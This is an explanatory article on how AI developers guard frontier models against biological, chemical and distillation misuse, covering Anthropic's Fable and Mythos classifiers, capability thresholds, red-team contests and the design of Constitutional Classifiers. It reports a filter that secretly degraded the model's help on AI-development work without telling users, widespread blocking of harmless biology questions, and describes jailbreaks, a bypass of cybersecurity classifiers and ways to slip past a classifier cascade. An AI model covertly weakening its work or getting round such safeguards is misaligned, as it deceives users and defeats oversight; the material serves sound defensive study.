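# Safeguards against the misuse of AI in biology, chemistry and the copying of AI models

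## The three kinds of misuse and the safeguards available

Companies that build the most capable AI models put special safeguards on three uses: help towards a biological weapon, help towards a chemical weapon, and the copying of a model's abilities into another model without the owner's permission. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a user from getting harmful help from a model, whether the model declines to answer or the company closes the user's account. This section covers the three uses together mainly because Anthropic, an American AI company, screens for all of them in its Claude Fable models.

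Misuse in biology means using a model to make, obtain or release a dangerous organism or toxin as a weapon. Developers aim their strongest measures at the most severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) catalogues measures against only severe, large-scale harm, such as the creation and release of a bioweapon.

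Chemical misuse involves a poisonous compound instead of an organism. A poison does not spread from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how much an attacker can make and disperse. The usual example is the 1995 attack in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, several people who work on biological risk also cite this case because they fear that AI tools could make an attack easier for the next such group.

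Copying differs from misuse in biology and chemistry because any harm comes from how the copy is later used. The copy may have the original's skill in science or programming but none of the restrictions that the owner built around the original.

### Distillation, theft and self-copying

People use "replicating a model" to mean three different things. The first is distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions, usually through its public service, and trains another model on the answers. The second is theft of the parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. A thief who has them can run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, treats theft as a computer security problem. Third, a model running as an autonomous agent might copy its own parameters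 to another machine. This could happen without a malicious user, and it is studied as part of the problem of losing control over AI. From here on, "copying" means distillation.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a large one, the teacher. Suppose someone wants a cheap model that can solve timetable problems. They send the teacher fifty thousand questions such as "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?" The teacher writes out its working: two hours takes the clock to 16:10 and another 35 minutes takes it to 16:45, so the journey is 2 hours 35 minutes. They store each question with its worked answer and train the student on the pairs. Each training step shifts the student's parameters a little, so that the teacher's next word becomes more probable given the question and the words before it. After enough pairs, the student can solve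 timetable problems that were not in the set.

A student model learns more from the steps of a solution than from an answer such as "2 hours 35 minutes", because the steps teach it a method that it can use on other questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that this makes reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, a prime target for people who distil without permission. Most developers now hide the full traces from users.

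Distillation is also an ordinary engineering technique. Companies distil their own large models into small ones that run on a phone, and some open models have licences that allow anyone to distil them. The taxonomy of biology safeguards lists distillation as a possible safeguard, because a developer could distil a specialist model that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed to build a weapon. What the Forum calls adversarial distillation typically breaks the owner's terms of use. It uses only the teacher's outputs, and little of the teacher's safety training carries over to the student. Answers about mathematics and code contain few refusals for the student to imitate, and the filters between the teacher and its users are separate systems, so copying the outputs does not copy them.

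### Terms

Uplift is what a person can do with a model's help beyond what they could do with other available sources. A baker gets no uplift from a bread recipe that is in any cookbook, but gets some if the model finds out which step is making their loaves collapse. Developers try to measure uplift in laboratory work. Anthropic gave expert teams a research task on bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and let them use Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model as of November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the result that 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This is the participants' own estimate, and a comparison with similar people who had the same task and no model would be stronger evidence.

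Knowledge or a request is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about that venom could come from a pharmacologist or from someone who wants to poison a person.

Real requests can be just as hard to classify. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* recounts a case from the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A user asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines, but it was worried partly because the researchers appeared to be civilians and planned to do the work at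 a military research institute.

A simple example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a cinema runs a chatbot that must never reveal how a film ends. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the chatbot that gets it to reveal an ending. A universal jailbreak works for nearly every film on the programme, which makes it a much worse problem for the cinema, because its user doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each film. The same applies to weapons, since building one requires answers to many questions. The cinema can hire people to look for jailbreaks before opening night, or write a program that tries thousands of prompts. Both are forms of red-teaming. If a customer asks what time the film ends and the chatbot refuses to answer, the refusal is a false positive, meaning that the safeguard has blocked a harmless request.

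### The layers of safeguard

Developers use several safeguards together because each one fails in some circumstances, and they hope that the safeguards will not all fail at once. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, takes the same approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, combining the model's training with blocking systems and monitoring. The safeguards below are listed roughly in the order they apply to a request.

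**Training data.** A developer can remove documents about weapons before training, using keyword lists or an AI system that sorts the texts. Because some material is dual use, filtering can also remove useful knowledge, such as papers about pathogens that teach a model to help with vaccines. A model can also sometimes infer a dangerous fact from harmless ones. Some researchers instead try to delete specific knowledge after training, a method called unlearning, but according to the Forum's taxonomy, modest effort may reverse it.

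**Trained refusals.** After a model's main training on text, the developer trains it on examples of good behaviour, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. Human raters, or another AI system following written principles, then score its answers, and further training favours those that score well. In a report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum points out that this changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Jailbreaks get around the trained behaviour to reach that knowledge. Training harder against jailbreaks risks making the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

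**Classifiers.** A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks the request, the answer or both, and flags or blocks anything in a forbidden area. It may be a general language model given a short instruction, or a model the developer trained for this task from a written set of rules. The kind that needs the least computation, a probe, uses the main model's internal calculations and adds almost no delay.

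With all of these safeguards, catching more dangerous requests means blocking more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million biology questions a day and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless question in a hundred would block about 10,000 harmless questions a day to catch at most ten dangerous ones. A fallback can reduce the disruption by passing blocked requests to a less capable model. For example, when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a biology question, Claude Opus 5 answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

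**Account monitoring and bans.** Some misuse becomes apparent only over weeks, through a series of questions that each look innocent. Developers therefore monitor accounts as well as single requests, and human reviewers can check what the software flags. Anthropic's September report described five cases of work that could have supported biological weapons, and the company banned the accounts. The users were working scientists, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, because the company keeps and examines their conversations.

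With **identity checks**, a company can ask users to prove who they are and what they work on, then loosen the safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes, known as trusted access. Anthropic builds its product line around the idea. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos. Stolen identities can defeat the checks, and honest researchers have to do the paperwork.

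**Limits on what the service reveals.** If a service hides the model's reasoning trace, someone trying to copy the model gets its answers but little of the reasoning behind them. Honest users also lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

Safeguards against misuse in biology and chemistry use the same layers. Any layer that judges one request at a time works poorly against distillation, because someone copying a model asks the same questions about algebra or code as paying customers.

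| Layer | Biology and chemistry | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes some weapons knowledge | No help: the skills at risk are the ones customers pay for |
| Trained refusals | In general use | Weak, since single requests look ordinary |
| Classifiers | Check requests and answers | Usable, though the signal lies mostly in patterns across requests |
| Account monitoring and bans | Catch slow gathering of information | Central |
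| Identity checks | Open fuller access to vetted scientists | Make it harder to run many accounts |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Little bearing | Reduce what a copier can collect |

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can provide a further safeguard in biology, outside the AI developers' control. They can compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the buyer is. The Forum noted in July 2025 that no law required this screening and that some sellers did not do it. Screening matters more as capable models spread to developers with weaker safeguards or become downloadable, because a company's classifiers and account checks do not apply when a person runs a model on their own computer.

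### The capability thresholds

Developers choose which layers of safeguards to put on a model based on what it can do. They test each new model first. If it crosses a threshold the company set in advance, the company must add safeguards, test those too, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, if it can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic considers whether the model would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes go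 from design through deployment, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

At CB-1, Anthropic promises trusted access, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. At CB-2, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It recommends that the whole industry go further at CB-2, with safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but it does not commit to meeting this standard alone.

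Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with them in September, places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, a judgment Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. In the exercise with expert teams, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the company's Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed it.

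Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, saying it wanted to track the threat of concern more closely. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording counts only the replacement of scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model might help. The complaint has some force, because a model that provided a method no living specialist knows would be hard to place under the new wording.

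OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023 and has two main levels, High and, above it, Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, which is close to CB-1. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises Critical in cybersecurity as finding unknown flaws in secure systems, or attacking well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model at that level in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI grades each field separately, so this rating does not indicate the model's level in biology. These definitions may change, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness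 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Placing a model on either scale is harder in biology than in cybersecurity, where testers can let it attack a simulated network. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that nobody can test the whole path to a bioweapon, because that would mean having someone build one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same article that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI adds.

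## Claude Fable 5 and its filters for biology, chemistry and distillation

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Since April it had limited the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. Organisations that already had the preview got Mythos 5, which came without the cybersecurity classifiers.

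Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could release the model sooner. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it doubted that this was still enough because well-funded attackers might want help with risky biological research and the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how changes to the shell of a harmless virus, of a type used to deliver gene therapies, would affect the shell's assembly. It did better than AI models built specially for proteins, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore stopped Fable 5 from answering most requests about biology and chemistry, whatever their purpose.

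### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check everything the model reads. If a student uploads lecture notes on viruses and asks for a summary, the notes can trigger a block even if the student typed nothing about biology. A block can also come partway through an answer.

At launch, a blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so the student got nothing they couldn't have had before Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also has its own, narrower filters, which would let the lecture notes through but should still stop a question about making a weapon.

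In Anthropic's apps, the student sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus. The student can switch back to Fable, but the notes remain in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a fallback only if their program requests one every time it calls the model (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Without a fallback, a blocked request stops and Anthropic's service returns a category for the block. At launch, the categories were cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking, a condensed form of its reasoning trace. With a fallback, if a classifier blocks the request before any output, Opus writes the whole answer, and only the accompanying data shows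 that the model changed. If the block comes later, the customer keeps the partial answer and Opus continues from there.

To catch attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people using the models through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Some customers found this unacceptable. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have held a copy of its secret questions.

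### How often the filters block a request

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no fallback. The share depends on what people use the model for, and outside testers found much higher rates of fallback or refusal in some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the refusal rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

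On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI also scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when each block counted as a failure. So in practice, a biologist who paid for Fable 5 in June was mostly using Opus 4.8. Programmers also noticed the filters. Anthropic recorded a block in 20.9% of attempts on a coding test.

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, but its help page still advised against using Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research or drug development. By then, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, while blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity still went to Opus 4.8.

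Anthropic also changed how it bills for blocked requests. At launch, it charged nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before any output. By September 2026 it charged for such requests in biology, distillation and frontier AI development, but still not in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. In the three areas where it applies, someone who sends many versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through, now has to pay for the blocked ones too.

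A biologist is also charged when the filter blocks a harmless question. Anthropic answers that its false positive rates are lowest in these areas. However, its September report on Fable 5.1 defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block, and the biology filter is intended to cover much of drug design. If the billing rule uses the same definition, a pharmacologist's blocked question about a new medicine does not count as a false positive, so the rate can be low even if many harmless questions cost money.

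### The filter on building AI models

A fourth filter covers a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that spread training over many machines. At launch, the filter made the model less effective at this work without telling the user, according to Anthropic's original announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The filter's methods included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal calculations.

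Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch. Researchers had a practical reason to object as well as a moral one, because if an experiment failed, they could not have known whether their idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the model. Within 48 hours, Anthropic replaced the hidden measure with a visible block and a fallback to Opus.

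Anthropic says the filter is meant to avoid speeding up other developers who build equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and the filter is a way of enforcing that rule against the companies most willing to break it.

### Why these areas belong together

In its launch announcement, Anthropic gives a separate reason for each filter. Together, the reasons suggest an argument for treating biology, chemistry and distillation as one problem. A single successful attack with a biological or chemical weapon could kill many people, so a safeguard that stops most attempts is not good enough. Harmful requests resemble harmless ones, so a strict filter will also block legitimate work. The filters do not apply to a copy of the model, so they achieve little if copying is easy.

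Distillation fits only part of this, because a single request does no damage. Someone copying the model needs thousands of answers to get anything useful.

Legitimate and harmful requests also look alike in cybersecurity, because a defender who looks for a flaw in order to repair it asks the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic also expected many people to try hard to defeat the cybersecurity filter, because cyberattacks can make money. But there are good reasons to treat cybersecurity separately. Most cyberattacks do not kill anyone, and the victims can often restore their systems. Defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers find them, which is why they got Mythos 5 on the first day, while biologists had to wait for a separate access programme. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cybersecurity but still added the blocks.

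### How much the models help

The claim that one success could be catastrophic is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much a model raises the chance of success, and the best controlled evidence predates Fable 5. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five. These numbers are too small to show that the models made people perform worse or to rule out a modest benefit.

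In a study from the same month, Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology tasks to do at a computer. Those with access to models were much more accurate than those without. The two results are compatible, because a written answer does not give anyone practical laboratory skills. The models in the laboratory trial were about a year older than Mythos 5, so the trial is not grounds for reassurance about Mythos 5.

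Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 mostly involved people with doctorates. In a chemistry exercise, seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift from the model, but the comparison group was very small. In a biology exercise, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario on paper with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

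Mythos 5 came closest to crossing the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic's line for novel weapons, in a harmless exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

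This is suggestive, but every pair had the model, so the exercise does not show how the generalists would have done without it. With only six pairs, differences between the people could also explain the ranking. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas they considered new and sometimes carried on with a plan after detecting a flaw in it. Anthropic judged that the model stayed below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team working on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

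The evidence that the model helps experts is therefore more worrying than the evidence that it helps novices, although it comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. It also explains the scope of the biology filter. A narrow filter on weapons questions can stop a novice who asks for instructions, but an expert team would ask for help with research that looks ordinary, and Anthropic could block those requests only by blocking a large part of biology.

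### Whether copying is a safety problem

One objection to the grouping is that distillation is mainly a commercial matter, in which one company loses money because another imitates its product. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, supports parts of this view in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She testified seven weeks before the launch of Fable 5 and treated distillation as a breach of contract and a threat to intellectual property.

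Toner also doubted that distillation explains the progress of Chinese AI companies, several of which American developers had accused of copying. In her account, distillation cannot reproduce a whole model, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying training data. Public information does not show how much it contributes. Toner warned that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example by taking staff away from detecting cyberattacks. But she did not go as far as the objection, and called distillation a serious concern.

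Anthropic answers the objection in one sentence of its launch announcement, saying that distilling Fable 5 could spread near-frontier abilities and that someone could release them without appropriate safeguards. This addresses the objection, because the damage from a copied model would fall on the public as well as on Anthropic. But the argument holds only if distillation is what makes the copy dangerous and the copy's owner leaves it without safeguards.

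Fable 5's biology filter makes the first of these less likely. Someone who tries to copy the model's skill in biology gets either a refusal or an answer from Opus. They can still collect answers about mathematics and code, and better general reasoning might make the copy more useful to a weapons team. Anthropic's announcement includes no measurement of that effect.

The commercial motive is also plain in Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which refers to the filter on AI development as "competitive use safeguards". This does not refute the safety argument, since a filter can protect both the public and the company's income. But Anthropic would have a reason to block copying even if the danger were small, so outsiders should want evidence about what a copied model can do.

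### The robustness tests cover only cybersecurity

Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards were robust enough for a general release. All the figures it published to support this come from attempts to defeat the cybersecurity classifiers. In the table, a tester "succeeds" by getting the model to do something those classifiers should block.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest with rewards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
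| Private contest with rewards | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 exchanges per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt one earlier jailbreak, and about five days on another method | Success on one serious task and several simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
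| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on its one task |

These are strong results for a filter that anyone can attack, but Anthropic lists several limits to the evidence. People in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar classifiers, not Fable 5 itself. Contestants could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The UK institute was still working when Anthropic launched the model, and warned against treating the time it had spent as a measure of how robust the safeguards are.

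The system card's table of contents lists a section on robustness for cybersecurity but none for biology, chemistry or distillation. The long chapter on chemical and biological risk covers what the model can do without its filters. In that chapter, Anthropic says that its measures significantly reduce the risk from novel weapons and that it will discuss the remaining risk in a later report. It also concedes that a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the parameters.

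The cybersecurity figures do not test the strength of the biology filter. A reasonable guess is that it was at least as strong as the cybersecurity filter. A filter that blocks nearly a whole subject should be harder to get past than one that has to pick out the dangerous part, because the attacker must hide the subject as well as the purpose. The figures are even less informative about distillation, where the attacker does not need forbidden answers.

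### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

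The suspension concerned only the safeguards for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past them. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's account mentions no failure of the filters for biology, chemistry or distillation.

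Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which creates a margin around the dangerous ones, and it says the researchers got only into that margin. When it gave the same tasks to less capable models, many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

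Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic and several other companies also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. They propose rating each jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people can find it.

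## Constitutional Classifiers and how they are built and tested

The filters that stop Fable 5 from answering questions about weapons are based on a method that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. A June 2026 article in Understanding AI, *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, explains those filters using two papers by Anthropic researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original method, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that takes far less compute to run. Both papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not the copying of models.

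### From a written list to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the first paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to list allowed content, because otherwise the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

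To turn the list of rules into a filter, the researchers need many examples of harmful and harmless conversations, which they have language models write. A model with no training in refusal writes requests for every category on the list, then writes both harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add harmless requests that contractors wrote. They then fine-tune an ordinary language model, which means they continue its training on the labelled examples, until it can label new conversations.

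For the cinema chatbot that must never reveal an ending, the constitution would allow questions about start times and actors and forbid questions about how a film ends. A language model would write thousands of conversations, with and without spoilers, about hundreds of films. A classifier trained on them should then catch a spoiler for a film that came out last week, because it has learned what spoilers have in common.

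If the cinema later decides to protect plot twists as well as endings, it edits the list and generates new examples, without anyone having to collect them by hand. AI developers can narrow or widen a filter in the same way, so the error rates in the two papers apply only to the lists the researchers used, and not to Fable 5, whose biology filter covers most of the subject. The day after Fable 5 launched, Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to the weaker model.

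### The first version

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the second classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

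One report looked like a complete success until the researchers traced it to a bug that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded that errors in the surrounding software can make even a perfect classifier ineffective.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that people could use and tested it automatically, without human attackers, on about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts concerning chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the attempts without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable in questions about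 chemistry.

The 4.4% average does not measure whether someone can find a jailbreak that works every time. Anthropic tested this publicly in February 2025 by inviting people to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

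Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how much a universal jailbreak helps an attacker. In the model, an attacker without one has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step towards a weapon, a figure taken from their most successful tester. If a project needs detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of getting every one is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker gets nearly all of them. The model overstates the safeguard's protection, because it treats the steps as independent and a real attacker could look for a missing answer elsewhere. The researchers offer it as an illustration, not an estimate of risk.

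### Judging the answer together with the request

The first version judged requests and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it.

This helps in the cinema example, where "Yes, in the last scene" is harmless on its own but is a spoiler if the customer had asked whether the detective dies.

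In tests, human attackers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the older design. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation, because a larger model had to process the answers as well as the requests.

### The cascade

To reduce computation, the researchers put a small classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large classifier. Only the large classifier can block anything, so the small one can raise many false alarms without annoying users. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar monitoring for Google's models, work on recognising objects in images showed in 2001 that a simple first filter could reject most cases and leave heavier computation for the doubtful ones. OpenAI also uses two stages, but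 its first stage looks for the topic of biology rather than signs of a jailbreak.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a forerunner of the 2026 paper, give the cost of such a system as

total cost = cost of the small classifier + *f* × cost of the large classifier

where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the small classifier passes on. In the 2026 cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the large classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software saved more, and the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier.

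If an attacker can get the small classifier in a cascade to rate a harmful exchange as harmless, the large classifier never checks it. The researchers tried to guard against this by setting the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own earlier tests.

### The linear probe

The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's remaining computation because it had to process everything. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, which needs almost no computation of its own.

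As a language model writes a token, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, one list in each of its layers. The model normally discards them after use. They carry information about the text, including whether it is harmful, and a probe is a simple formula for extracting that information:

*p* = σ(*W* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations from all the layers at the current token. *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the researchers find by training on labelled exchanges. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Adding the constant *b* gives a score, which can be any number. The sigmoid function σ turns the score into a probability *p*, between 0 and 1, that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 3 becomes 95%, and a score of −3 becomes 5%.

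Suppose a model had only three activations, with values 2, −1 and 0.5, the probe's weights were 1, 0.5 and 2, and *b* was −1. The score would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability about 82%.

Real models have many more activations, but the sum still takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with four billion parameters, takes about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

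**Smoothing.** A probe that scores every token will sometimes jump at a single alarming word in a harmless text, such as a history essay. During training, the researchers therefore average the score over the latest 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, that token alone would give an almost 100% probability of harm. The average of the 16 is −3, which gives about 5%, so the essay is not stopped. A harmful passage should score high on many tokens in a row, which raises its average too. The researchers tried several window sizes and found that about 16 worked best. In the running service, they use a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which requires storing only one number instead of 16.

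**The weighted loss.** Training needs a measure of how wrong the probe is, called the loss. This posed a problem because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. For example, two answers from the cinema's chatbot might both begin "The film follows a detective who returns to her home town", after which one reveals the ending and the other gives the start times. The first is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless", so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, although there is nothing wrong with it.

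The researchers solve this by giving each token a weight that grows exponentially with its smoothed score, so a token that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. In the answer with the spoiler, the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, provided that it gives a high score once the ending appears. In the harmless answer, a single confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty, which suits a filter that cuts off everything after the first flag.

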